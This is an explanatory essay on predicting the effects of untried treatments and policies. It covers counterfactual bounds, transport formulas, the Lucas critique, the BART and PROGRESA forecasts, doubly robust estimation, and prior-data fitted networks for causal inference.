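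Much of the useful information in the counterfactual figures is also available without them. The minimum of 15 per cent harmed in the clinic came from the decliners, who make up half of all patients and whose recovery rate falls by 30 percentage points if they are treated. Without using counterfactuals, a doctor could ask each patient which option he would choose and provide it, and 85 per cent would recover instead of 70. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches will always agree about whether a treatment does harm.

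The objection is weaker when a researcher has to decide whether to look for a test that predicts who will respond. If the treatment helps 40 per cent of patients and harms 30 per cent, a perfect test would raise the recovery rate from 70 to 100 per cent. If it helps 10 per cent and harms nobody, a test would not raise the rate at all. The researcher has to decide whether the search is worthwhile before she has its results, so she cannot wait to learn from it which patients respond, as Dawid might suggest. She can use the bounds to work out how much she could hope to gain.

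### Mr B's choice and Mr A's death

Tian and Pearl use the same invented figures for a choice about the future and a lawsuit about the past. The figures are deaths per 1,000 patients for a painkiller that half the patients in the records took.

| Source | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients' own choice | 2 | 28 |

Mr B has survived his disease so far without taking the drug. He is thinking of starting it and wants to know how likely it is to kill him. The records suggest 0.2 per cent and the trial 1.6 per cent, but neither figure is for people who, like him, have survived without the drug. Imagine 2,000 patients, half of whom choose the drug. If all 2,000 took it, the trial's rate implies 32 deaths. The records' rate implies that 2 of these would be among the 1,000 who choose the drug, so the other 30 would be among the 1,000 who don't.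 Without the drug, 28 of those 1,000 die and 972 survive, like Mr B. The 30 may include all 28 who die anyway, in which case the drug would kill only 2 of the 972, or none of them, in which case it would kill 30. Mr B's risk is therefore between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, provided that his susceptibility to the drug hasn't changed.

Tian and Pearl express this risk as a counterfactual, but they note that a trial on surviving non-users would measure it directly. Dawid can therefore accept the question as one about an intervention on people with Mr B's history. Nobody has run such a trial, so the counterfactual calculation is used instead.

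Mr A chose to take the drug and died, and his family is suing the manufacturer. They need to know whether he would have lived without it, which no clinical trial could measure. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) makes the same distinction with a headache. Ann can decide whether to take an aspirin by asking what it is likely to do. Once she has taken it and feels better, asking whether the aspirin was responsible is a different question, and legal cases usually involve this second kind. To help answer such questions in court, *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) adopts Pearl's definition of the probability that an exposure was necessary for an outcome and derives bounds on it.

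The invented figures imply with certainty that the drug killed Mr A. At the trial's death rate for untreated patients, 28 of the 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. But 28 people already die among those who avoid it, so none of those who choose it would have died without it. Both users who died, including Mr A, would therefore have lived. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the trial showed only a small increase in deaths.

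A small error in the data would remove this certainty. If the true death rate without the drug were 1.5 per cent instead of 1.4, there would be 30 deaths without it, including two among the users. These might be the same two users who died with it or two others, so the probability that the drug killed Mr A could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A real court would therefore need very precise data from matching populations before it relied on such a calculation.

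Courts have often used a simpler rule, holding an exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk. When there is no confounding, the probability that the exposure was necessary is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. An RR above 2 therefore means the exposure is more likely than not to be the cause. An RR below 2 doesn't show the opposite, because the formula gives only a minimum. In the trial of Mr A's drug, RR was 16/14, which would put the minimum at 12.5 per cent.

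## What can be predicted when there is no similar case?

Suppose a neighbouring town wants to adopt the clinic's treatment. Nobody there has had it, so the town has no treated cases of its own to learn from. In the clinic's randomised trial, 70 per cent of treated patients recovered, but half of the clinic's patients were mild cases, and 80 per cent of the town's are severe. With treatment, mild patients recovered 90 per cent of the time and severe patients 50 per cent. If those rates also hold in the town, we should expect

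0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58 per cent

of treated patients to recover there, not 70. Without treatment the figure would be 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 per cent. The benefit is still 10 percentage points, but only because the treatment helps both groups equally. If it had added 20 points for mild patients and nothing for severe ones, the average benefit would be 10 points at the clinic and only 4 in the town.

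Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call such a calculation a transport formula. They write P for probabilities in the population that took part in the experiment and P* for probabilities in the new one:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here z is a group, such as severe patients. The first term on the right comes from the experiment and the second from a survey of the new population, which doesn't have to include anyone who has had the treatment. Demographers have used sums like this for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to know when such a sum gives the correct answer.

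The drug's effect within each group must be the same in the town as in the clinic. That would be false if the town's severe patients were older than the clinic's and age affected recovery, or if the town's nurses gave the drug at the wrong times. No one can check this against the town's records, because they contain no treated patients. The trial must also have included patients from every group found in the town.

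### Reweighting by the wrong characteristic

Suppose the clinic recorded whether patients arrived by ambulance but not how severe their illness was. 80 per cent of severe patients and 20 per cent of mild ones come by ambulance, so half of all patients do. The ride has no effect on recovery. With treatment, 58 per cent of ambulance patients recover, compared with 82 per cent of the others.

In the town, 68 per cent of patients come by ambulance, so the transport formula gives 0.68 × 58 + 0.32 × 82, or about 66 per cent. This reweighting would give the wrong answer in either of two cases. If the town has cheaper ambulances but the same mix of patients as the clinic, the right answer is 70 per cent. If instead 80 per cent of its patients are severe and they use ambulances just as the clinic's patients do, the right answer is 58 per cent.

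Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example of applying results from a trial in Los Angeles to New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the investigators recorded only language skills, which correlate with age. New Yorkers may differ in language skills because they differ in age, or because they learn languages earlier. The recorded data fit both explanations, so an investigator has to know why the populations differ as well as how much.

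Reweighting also goes wrong when the treatment changes the characteristic, as with the drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. At any given blood pressure, treated and untreated patients have strokes equally often, so weighting both by a new city's overall mix of blood pressures would imply that the drug does nothing. The correct weights are the shares of patients who would have high and low blood pressure if they took the drug. If only half of the new city's patients would have low blood pressure on the drug, compared with 80 per cent in the original population, their stroke rate on it would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 per cent, rather than 8 per cent.

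Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of which variables affect which and mark every mechanism that might differ between the population studied and the new one. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for determining from the diagram whether an experimental result can be carried over and, if so, the formula for doing it. The investigator needs some knowledge of the two populations to decide which mechanisms to mark. If she has to mark them all, she can learn nothing about the new population from the experiment.

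### When people respond to the policy

A new policy can change how people behave, even in the same place. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this undermined the way governments evaluated economic policy, an argument known as the Lucas critique. The equations in their models described how people had made decisions under earlier policies. Since the best decision depends on what people expect the government to do, a change of policy will change the equations too.

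The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that in some country

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For decades the government has kept inflation at about 2 per cent, and everyone expects 2 per cent. In years when inflation happens to be 4 per cent, unemployment is 5 per cent, and in years when it is zero, unemployment is 7 per cent. An economist who studies these records will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment.

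The government now decides to aim for 6 per cent inflation permanently. The old pattern implies that unemployment will fall to 4 per cent, and at first it may. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 per cent. The economist could not have learned this from a longer record under the old policy, because expected inflation never changed during that time. To predict it, she needed to know that expected inflation affects unemployment and how people form their expectations.

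Economists responded by trying to build models from things a policy wouldn't change, such as what people want and what they can afford, and then working out how people would adapt. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a method for simulating a new policy in an existing model while letting expectations adjust to it. It applies the method to versions of two models of the US economy, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, to simulate what would happen if the money supply grew at different constant rates.

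This approach faces a version of the same objection, which Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits to Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon. Governments have reasons for changing policy too. If people understand those reasons, they will partly expect the change, so a model that treats it as a complete surprise gets their expectations wrong. Grossman distinguishes counterfactuals from forecasts and proposes modelling the government's choices as well. Forecasting what a government will do requires such a model. Someone who only wants to know what would happen under a different policy can assume that policy without modelling why the government chose it, but still has to decide what people would have expected.

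According to the Lucas critique, a policy change breaks a regularity only if people notice the change and have a reason to act differently. Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and looked for other causes.

### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s San Francisco was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, and planners needed to know how many people would use it. Most transport planners relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them. It is hard to use such a model to predict how many people will use a kind of transport that the city has never had.

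The economist Daniel McFadden decided to model individual travellers instead, as he recalls in Access Magazine, a magazine about transport research. He assumed that each person chooses the option that suits her best, given its features and her own tastes. If V is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as travel time and cost, the probability that she chooses option j is

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σ exp(Vₖ),

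where the sum covers all the options she has. The weights come from trips that people already make. Suppose exp(V) is 16 for a commuter's car and 4 for her bus, so she drives with a probability of 80 per cent. If the planned fare and timetable give the train a value of 5, the total rises to 25, and the model predicts that she will take the train 20 per cent of the time, drive 64 per cent and take the bus 16 per cent. No one has ridden the train, but people have waited at stops, walked to them and paid fares, and the model puts the new option together from these familiar parts.

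McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, after BART had opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of trips to work. The team predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2.

This is an impressive result, especially as the team made its forecast before anyone could know the answer. But McFadden says they were to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. One might expect the second error from the formula, because in the example the train takes a fifth of the commuter's car trips and a fifth of her bus trips, although a train is a much closer substitute for a bus than for a car. Errors in different parts of the forecast must have roughly cancelled out, and they might not in another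 city.

Another article in Access Magazine (2016) reports that few later forecasts for rail systems elsewhere came close to the actual number of passengers, although planners could have used McFadden's published models. BART's own first forecast had been 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400. These failures show that one accurate forecast is little evidence that the next will be accurate. They don't count against McFadden's method in particular, because forecasters who want a railway built may choose optimistic assumptions whatever model they use.

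### A subsidy that no family had received

In 1997 Mexico's government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. Families had not previously received such payments or paid school fees that varied from place to place, so there were no past differences in the price of schooling from which to estimate the effect of a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used children's wages instead, because a family loses the wage when a child goes to school instead of working.

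Wages can help us predict the effect of a new school subsidy. Suppose a family has an income of 100 pesos a week and a son who could earn 30. With a subsidy of 20 pesos for sending him to school, the family would have 120 pesos if he went to school and 130 if he worked. Another family with no subsidy, an income of 120 pesos and a son who could earn 10 faces the same choice between 120 and 130 pesos. If the two families have the same preferences, we can use the second family's decision to predict what the first would do with the subsidy. The model therefore lets us find similar cases for the new policy.

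Todd and Wolpin (2023) use this reasoning in *The Best of Both Worlds* to evaluate a hypothetical welfare benefit. The reasoning assumes that people treat money from the government like any other money. If people were ashamed to accept a benefit, researchers could not detect that shame in data from people who had never been offered one.

For PROGRESA, Todd and Wolpin built a more elaborate model. In it, a married couple decides each year whether to try for another baby and whether each of their children will go to school, work or stay at home, considering how these decisions will affect later years. Households fall into three types with different preferences and earning power. Todd and Wolpin solve the model backwards from the couple's last decision, because the value of each choice depends on the choices that follow it.

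The government had randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the programme or serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to families in the control villages and to families in the programme villages before payments began. They then predicted what families in the programme villages would do with the subsidy. Because the villages were assigned at random, a bad prediction would suggest a fault in the model rather than a difference between the villages.

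For children aged 12 to 15, Todd and Wolpin's model predicted the attendance rate with the subsidy to within one percentage point of the actual rate, which was about three-quarters for both girls and boys. Most of these children would have gone to school anyway, so predicting the change in attendance is a harder test. For girls in the villages that later received the programme, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 points, while the experiment gave 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison.

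They calculated that rise by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. The model tended to predict attendance without the subsidy a few points too low, so subtracting that prediction instead would probably have made the predicted rise too large. As with BART, some of the accuracy seems to come from errors that cancelled out.

The model did worse for boys. It predicted about the same effect for them as for girls, but the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Todd and Wolpin had studied only families without land. Among all families, the effect on boys was similar to the effect on girls, so the small effect on boys in families without land may be partly due to chance.

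The model's clearest failure was with children who had fallen behind but had finished sixth grade. It overpredicted their attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. The government would particularly have wanted to know how these children would respond, because they were at the point of going on to junior secondary school, where the programme paid its largest subsidies. But the sample included few of them, and the experiment did not measure the effect on them precisely.

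The model's predictions over longer periods were also inaccurate. Starting only from the circumstances of each marriage, it predicted that without the programme, 19.8 per cent of girls and 22.8 per cent of boys would complete ninth grade. Among people aged 16 to 20 in eligible households in 1997, the actual figure was about 31 per cent for both sexes.

That error matters because Todd and Wolpin used the same long-run simulations to compare policies that the government had not tried. They predicted that PROGRESA would raise schooling by about half a year per child. If the government stopped paying for the early grades, which nearly all children complete anyway, and raised the later payments by 43 per cent, schooling could rise by a further 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys at the same cost. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago also found a large benefit from moving money to the later grades,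 using a quite different model in which each child's schooling depends only on the child's own interests. Their agreement makes the conclusion more believable, though both teams used data from the same experiment.

A simpler method has sometimes beaten a detailed model. Keane and Wolpin modelled the careers of young American men and forecast which jobs they would have later. According to Todd and Wolpin, the model forecast blue-collar employment worse than a purely statistical method did, but white-collar employment better.

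### Which assumptions can be seen, and which are needed

Economists who distrust models like this also like to cite PROGRESA. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, credit the programme's randomised trial with great influence on policy, and quote one of its investigators as saying it was why thirty countries had similar programmes. They argue that economics became more believable when researchers concentrated on design, by looking for real experiments or for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control divide people almost at random.

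Angrist and Pischke contrast this with Isaac Ehrlich's research in the 1970s, which concluded that the death penalty deters murder. The US Supreme Court cited it in the 1976 decision that allowed executions to resume. Ehrlich knew that murder rates could affect the number of executions as well as the reverse, and tried to separate the two effects using population, past spending on police and other variables. But he didn't explain why these variables would isolate the effect of executions. Critics found that his result depended heavily on data from the 1960s, when murders may have risen for other reasons. Angrist and Pischke think the underlying fault was that he hadn't found differences in execution rates like those an experiment would create. LaLonde's study of job training, in which reasonable methods gave very different answers, helped persuade many economists that statistical adjustment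 was not enough.

Michael Keane replied in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* that design-based research makes just as many assumptions but leaves them unstated. His main example is Angrist's own study of the Vietnam draft lottery. Men with low lottery numbers were more likely to serve. Angrist compared men with low and high numbers, divided the difference in their later earnings by the difference in the share who served, and concluded that service had reduced white men's earnings by about 15 per cent.

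Keane uses invented figures to show how such a number can differ from the average effect. Every man would earn $100 without military service. A fifth of men would earn $120 after serving, and they volunteer whatever their lottery number. The rest would earn $80 after serving and serve only if drafted, as a fifth of them are if they have low numbers. Among men with high numbers, 20 per cent serve and average earnings are $104. Among men with low numbers, 36 per cent serve and the average is $100.80. The method divides the difference in earnings by the difference in the share who serve, which gives an effect of −$3.20/0.16 = −$20. If every man served, the average effect would be −$12.

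A defender of the method can answer that −$20 is the right figure for men who served only because of the draft. Guido Imbens and Angrist had pointed out in 1994 that, when effects differ between people, the method measures the effect on those whose behaviour the lottery changed. That figure is useful for deciding how to compensate reluctant conscripts, but it is the wrong one for estimating how military service affects a typical man.

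Keane's other objections are harder to answer. Some men may have stayed at university to avoid the draft, while others had their studies interrupted. Men with low numbers may also have put less effort into their careers because they expected to be called up, even if they never were. The difference in earnings would then reflect all these responses as well as service itself. Even if service alone explains the loss, we can't tell from the study whether the cause was injury, lost schooling or lost civilian experience. An army would need to know the cause to predict the effect of service today, without a draft or a war in Vietnam.

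Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston, who study how firms compete, made the same complaint. In a reply to Angrist and Pischke quoted in The Incidental Economist's *IO vs Labor Economics*, they describe economic models and credible research designs as complements. A good design shows how people responded to a past change, but predicting their response to a different one requires a model. Critics went further and accused design-based researchers of looking for "good answers instead of good questions". Angrist and Pischke wrote that this did not worry them much. Todd and Wolpin note that in the same year Angus Deaton criticised the role of field experiments in development economics and Imbens published a response.

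Keane is right that every study needs assumptions, but some need stronger ones than others. To find out whether PROGRESA raised attendance, an investigator needs random assignment and villages that don't affect one another, but not a theory of how families decide. To predict what would happen if the government doubled the payments, she might assume that the effect would double too. Todd and Wolpin's model gives nearly the same answer, with girls gaining 0.54 years of schooling from the original subsidy and another 0.47 from doubling it. But she has no obvious way to predict from the trial what would happen if the government gave families money whether or not their children went to school. The model predicts about a fifth of the original effect on schooling, at a far higher cost. Any prediction for that policy requires some theory of how families decide, and it is better to write that theory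 down so that others can criticise it.

Since 2010 the two sides have moved closer together. Keane had already urged modellers to test their models much more, and Attanasio (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, recommends using models together with randomised trials. Todd and Wolpin's 2023 review describes many studies that do so. Some researchers fit a model to one arm of a trial and use it to predict the other, as David Wise did with a housing subsidy in 1985 and Todd and Wolpin later did in Mexico.

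Frank Schorfheide and Wolpin explained in 2016 why a government might want to keep some of its data from the researchers it hires. Researchers who see all the data can keep adjusting a model until it fits, so a good fit is poor evidence that the model can predict anything new. In their numerical example, the government does best by giving the researchers data from only the treated group or only the control group.

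Economists still disagree about which group to hold back. Holding back the treated group gives the more relevant test, because the researchers have to predict how people behave under a policy they have not seen. But if people are ashamed to accept a benefit, researchers can learn this only from the treated group, so they must fit the model to that group and predict how the control group behaves without the benefit.

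## How can observed cases and a model be combined?

Researchers can hold back data from part of a trial and use those observed cases to test a model. Observed cases can also replace or correct a model's prediction, and which is better depends partly on the number of cases.

Suppose Eva's surgeon wants to know how many days patients like her take, on average, to walk unaided after a hip replacement. Their recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 days. He can average the times of n past patients or use a model of how bone and muscle heal. We can compare the two methods by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. This error equals the variance due to chance plus the square of the bias, the error that remains however many cases there are.

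If the past patients are a fair sample of patients like Eva, their average has no bias and a variance of 100/n. A model that always gives the same answer has no variance, so if its answer is 2 days too high, its mean squared error is 4.

| Past patients | Fair sample | Sample off by 3 days | Model off by 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 34 | 4 |
| 25 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 9.01 | 4 |

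The model is better than a fair sample of fewer than 25 patients and worse than a larger one. But if the past patients were fitter than Eva and recovered 3 days faster on average, the sample's error never falls below 9, and the model is better than a sample of any size.

A weighted average of the two estimates can be more accurate than either one. With 25 fair cases, each estimate alone has a mean squared error of 4, but their midpoint has an error of 2, because halving an error divides its square by four, and a quarter of 4 plus a quarter of 4 is 2. In general, the best weight to give a fair sample of n cases is b²/(b² + 100/n), where b is the model's bias. But the surgeon doesn't know b. If the model were 6 days off, the midpoint would have an error of 10, compared with 4 for the cases alone. Comparing the model with his 25 cases helps only a little, because their average has a standard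 error of 2 days, as large as the bias he is trying to detect.

### Correcting a model with its own mistakes

Hospitals and advertisers often want to know how well a new rule for choosing actions would work, but they only have records of actions chosen by an old rule. In the direct method, a researcher fits a model that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics and the action, then averages its predictions for the actions the new rule would choose. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes this method as notorious for its large bias. If the old rule rarely chose the actions that the new one favours, the model had few examples of them to learn from.

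Importance weighting does without a model of outcomes. It counts each past case by the probability that the new rule would choose the action that person received, divided by the probability that the old rule would, as in *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020). Suppose the clinic has enough of its treatment for 750 of its 1,000 patients, and plans to treat every mild patient and half of the severe ones, chosen by lot. Its doctors used to treat 20 per cent of mild patients and 80 per cent of severe ones. A treated mild patient therefore counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, a treated severe patient 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and an untreated severe patient 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. Untreated mild patients don't count, because the new rule would leave no mild patient untreated. The recoveries in the records then add up to

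90 × 5 + 200 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5 = 675,

so the clinic can expect 67.5 per cent of patients to recover under a rule that nobody has followed. The estimate has no bias if the probabilities are right and severity is the only confounder. But dividing by a small probability can make it very noisy, as *Reduced-Rank Multi-objective Policy Learning and Optimization* (2024) points out.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighted cases to correct them. For the average outcome if everyone received the treatment, the formula is

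estimate = (1/n) Σ [ m(xᵢ) + (aᵢ/e(xᵢ)) × (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) ].

Here m(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for a treated person with characteristics xᵢ, and yᵢ is what happened to that person. The propensity score is e(xᵢ), and aᵢ is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else. The residual, yᵢ − m(xᵢ), is the amount by which the model was wrong.

Suppose a model predicts that 70 per cent of the clinic's 500 severe patients would recover with treatment. Doctors treated 400 of them, and only 50 per cent of those recovered. The residual, which is the outcome minus the prediction, is +30 points for the 200 who recovered and −70 for the 200 who didn't, so the average is −20. Because 80 per cent of the patients were treated, each treated patient is counted 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, so that the 400 represent all 500. The weighted residuals average −20 points over the whole group, and adding this to the model's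 prediction gives an estimate of 70 − 20 = 50 per cent.

If the propensity scores are right, the correction removes the model's average error, as it did here. The estimate is also right on average when the weights are wrong but the model is right, because the residuals then average zero at each level of severity. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) traces the idea to statistical work on incomplete data that began in 1976. An earlier paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), concluded from experiments that the method "virtually always improves" on weighting alone.

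If the model and the weights are both wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose a researcher believes that doctors treated only a quarter of the severe patients, and so gives each treated patient a weight of 4 instead of 1.25. The weighted residuals then average 0.8 × 4 × (−20) = −64 points. Her corrected estimate is 6 per cent, which is much further from the truth than the model's original 70 per cent.

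The correction can also fail with the right weights if there are too few cases. If doctors had treated only four severe patients, the average residual would have a standard error of 25 points, so correcting the model would typically introduce a larger error than the 20 points it removed. The correction would reduce mean squared error only with at least seven treated patients. With no treated patients, there would be no residuals to average. San Francisco's planners were in the same position before the railway opened.

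As with the simpler adjustments, adding more cases cannot correct for a confounder that is missing from the records, such as help at home.

### Do imagined outcomes count as evidence?

A model can also fill in the outcomes that nobody observed, but adding these to the records can make an estimate seem more precise when nobody has learned anything new. If the clinic predicted that 50 of its 100 untreated severe patients would have recovered with treatment, and added all 100 to the 400 it did treat, the recovery rate would stay at 50 per cent, but its standard error would seem to fall from 2.5 points to 2.2. With 10,000 imagined patients, it would seem to fall to 0.5.

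Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar result in a model that treats rules and analogies in the same way. A state of the world is a complete history of circumstances and outcomes, and a hypothesis is a set of such histories. The rule "raising prices always loses customers" is the set of histories in which every price rise loses customers. The analogy "this year will turn out like last year" is the set in which both years have the same outcome. The reasoner gives each hypothesis an initial weight and discards those that events contradict. To make a prediction, she adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that imply each outcome and compares the totals.

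A person can answer a counterfactual question using the hypotheses that fit what happened and are also compatible with the condition that didn't occur. "What would have happened if I had put my hand in the fire?" is easy to answer because the rules and analogies that meet both conditions lead to the same prediction.

Suppose a baker kept his prices the same last year and is now thinking of raising them. He began with three hypotheses: price rises always lose customers, never do, or do so only in a recession. Two years ago he raised his prices during a boom and lost customers, which rules out the last two. He is therefore certain that he would have lost customers if he had raised his prices last year. Should he add this prediction to his records as another case?

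The imagined outcome would not change his prediction for this year. It could do so only by eliminating a hypothesis that allowed a different outcome last year. But he was certain about last year because no surviving hypothesis with any weight allowed a different outcome. The argument works for any number of hypotheses, including analogies.

Di Tillio and colleagues expect a similar result when the reasoner is uncertain and gives each imagined outcome a probability. The average of her predictions over those outcomes should equal her original prediction.

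The theorem applies to a logically omniscient reasoner, who has thought of every hypothesis in advance and knows everything each one implies. Di Tillio and colleagues compare it to Gerhard Gentzen's theorem in logic that anything that can be proved using an intermediate result can also be proved without it. Mathematicians still use intermediate results because they can't see at once everything that follows from their axioms.

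For the same reason, a real baker might gain from imagining last year. While working out what his customers would have done, he might remember that the only other bakery in town was closed that year, so they would have had nowhere else to go. If he had never considered competition, he now has a new hypothesis to check against his real records. He might also realise that his old rule implies something he doesn't believe, and give the rule less weight.

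Imagining outcomes can also add assumptions. Statisticians who fill in missing data make an assumption about how the data arose, which improves their predictions if it is roughly right. Di Tillio and colleagues warn that people may instead fill in outcomes that suit their existing political opinions.

### Replanning a route through quicksand

*Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences* (Yang and Gerstenberg, 2025) tested whether imagining alternatives helps people learn. Participants guided an agent across a desert of 24 tiles and tried to avoid quicksand. Safe tiles never turned into quicksand, while unsafe ones did on 80 per cent of days, so seeing quicksand once proved a tile unsafe. Participants planned a whole route, then watched the agent walk it and reveal the tiles it stepped on. They made 15 trips across each desert, with varying starting points and goals.

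The first study had 60 participants in three equal groups. The experience group only made the trips. After each trip, the new-day group also planned a route from another starting point on an imaginary new day. The same-day group imagined returning to a point on the trip they had just made and planned a better route from there. Nobody found out how an imagined route would have turned out.

The same-day group took the exercise seriously, and their imagined routes crossed fewer unsafe tiles than the new-day group's. But on real trips they did about as well as the experience group. They crossed an estimated 4.67 unsafe tiles, against the new-day group's 4.82, and the 95 per cent interval for that comparison narrowly included no difference.

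In a second study, with 98 participants, Yang and Gerstenberg added an exam to check whether replanning might have taught people things that didn't show up in their routes. Half the participants replanned each trip and half did not, and all marked each tile as safe or unsafe in the exam. The estimated effect of replanning was 0.24 more correct tiles out of 24 (95 per cent interval −1.01 to 1.48), so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

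These results fit the theorem, but they are a weak test of whether imperfect reasoners can gain from counterfactuals. The instructions explained how the quicksand worked, so participants had no new kind of hypothesis to discover and mainly had to remember which tiles they had seen. Yang and Gerstenberg suggest that imagining alternatives may help more when good plans are complicated. They also note that the effort of replanning may have cancelled out its benefits, and that people who weren't asked to imagine alternatives may have done so anyway.

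### Training on simulated worlds

Imagined cases can also teach a method for analysing real ones. One such method is Bayesian. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, a strict Bayesian gives weight only to single, complete histories. She can't answer counterfactual questions at all, because no history contains both the price the baker charged and the price he didn't. She could answer them if she gave probabilities to structural causal models instead, since these determine what each action would lead to. Faced with a new dataset, she would work out how well each model fits it and average their answers. This takes far too much computation in most cases, so several teams have trained neural networks to approximate it. The training repeats four steps:

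1. Draw a causal model at random.
2. Use it to generate a table of observations, as if people had chosen their own actions.
3. Set the action from outside in the same model, and compute the outcome.
4. Adjust the network so that it predicts this outcome more accurately from the table alone.

Once a network has been trained on datasets simulated from random causal models, a researcher can enter a real table and get an estimate without further training. The network learns from similar cases, but each case is an entire dataset, and a causal model supplies the outcome that nobody could observe in real life. Researchers call it a prior-data fitted network because the random causal models serve as the Bayesian prior.

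This training should help most where real cases are scarce. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) uses simulated data with eight yes-or-no characteristics, and many combinations of these characteristics contain nobody. In one combination of eight people, all six who were unexposed had the outcome and neither of the two who were exposed did, so a direct comparison gives an effect of −100 percentage points. That estimate isn't credible with so few people, and a network trained on many datasets can learn to discount it.

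In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated interventions in a wide variety of causal models, including some with unmeasured confounders. They tested it on six causal structures, with 100 new simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than ordinary prediction methods did, and about as well as methods that were given information about which variables affected which. A network trained on the same causal models to predict ordinary observations did much worse, so the improvement seems to come from training on simulated interventions.

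In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) used only simulated worlds without unmeasured confounding. They took tables of real or synthetic data and relabelled two columns as the average outcomes with and without a treatment. They then assigned the treatment at random, with probabilities that depended only on the recorded characteristics. They ranked their network against other methods on 310 datasets with known effects. Its average rank was 2.3 at estimating effects for people with particular characteristics, while the next best method averaged 3.6. It was about level with the best of the older methods at estimating the average effect for everyone.

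That is impressive for a network that had no training on the test datasets, but the tests leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is unmeasured confounding. Of the 310 datasets, 200 are based on LaLonde's job-training data, in which the trainees may have differed from the survey men in ways that nobody recorded. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this benchmark simulates outcomes from recorded characteristics alone, so unrecorded differences cannot affect them. Robertson and colleagues also used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law-school grades, but they took the correct answers from widely accepted causal diagrams rather than experiments.

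### Which worlds went into the training?

The clinic's records would look the same if the treatment added 10 points or if it did nothing and help at home explained the difference. A network that receives only the records must give the same estimate in both cases. CausalPFN was trained only on worlds without unmeasured confounding, so if it learned perfectly from that training, it would estimate 10 points.

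A network trained on both kinds of world has a different problem. *FADO* (2026) shows that such a network, trained to minimise squared error, learns an average over all the causal models that fit the data equally well, weighted by how common they were in the simulations. Suppose the effect was 10 points in four-fifths of the simulated worlds that fit the clinic's records and zero in the rest. The network would estimate 8 points, which is wrong in every one of those worlds, and adding more patients would not change the estimate.

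Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Bayesian estimate converges to the true answer for almost all the simulated worlds if and only if the observed data determine that answer in almost all of them. This is a good reason to exclude confounded worlds from the training, but a real clinic's records may still be confounded.

A network can also express uncertainty by giving a range of answers. When Robertson and colleagues left a confounder out of the data, Do-PFN's ranges were wide and contained the true outcome about as often as they should. But those test datasets came from simulations much like its training simulations. Balazadeh and colleagues trained a network on one family of equations and tested it on another, and its ranges contained the truth much less often than they should have. They largely fixed this by widening the ranges until enough of the observed outcomes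 fell inside. Checking ranges against observed outcomes can't detect a hidden confounder, though, because a model can predict those outcomes accurately and still be wrong about what the treatment does.

*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) states that existing networks cannot warn users when the data don't determine the effect. This is a little unfair to Do-PFN, because its wide ranges give some warning. But a user can't tell from a wide range alone whether the cause is a hidden confounder or too few patients, and data from more patients would fix only the second problem.

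*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared these networks with methods in which a person chooses the causal procedure. The comparison used 40 simulated worlds and four versions of the data from each, all four having the same true effects. One version recorded the confounder. The others replaced it with the step through which the treatment worked, a lottery that influenced who received the treatment, or two noisy measurements of the confounder.

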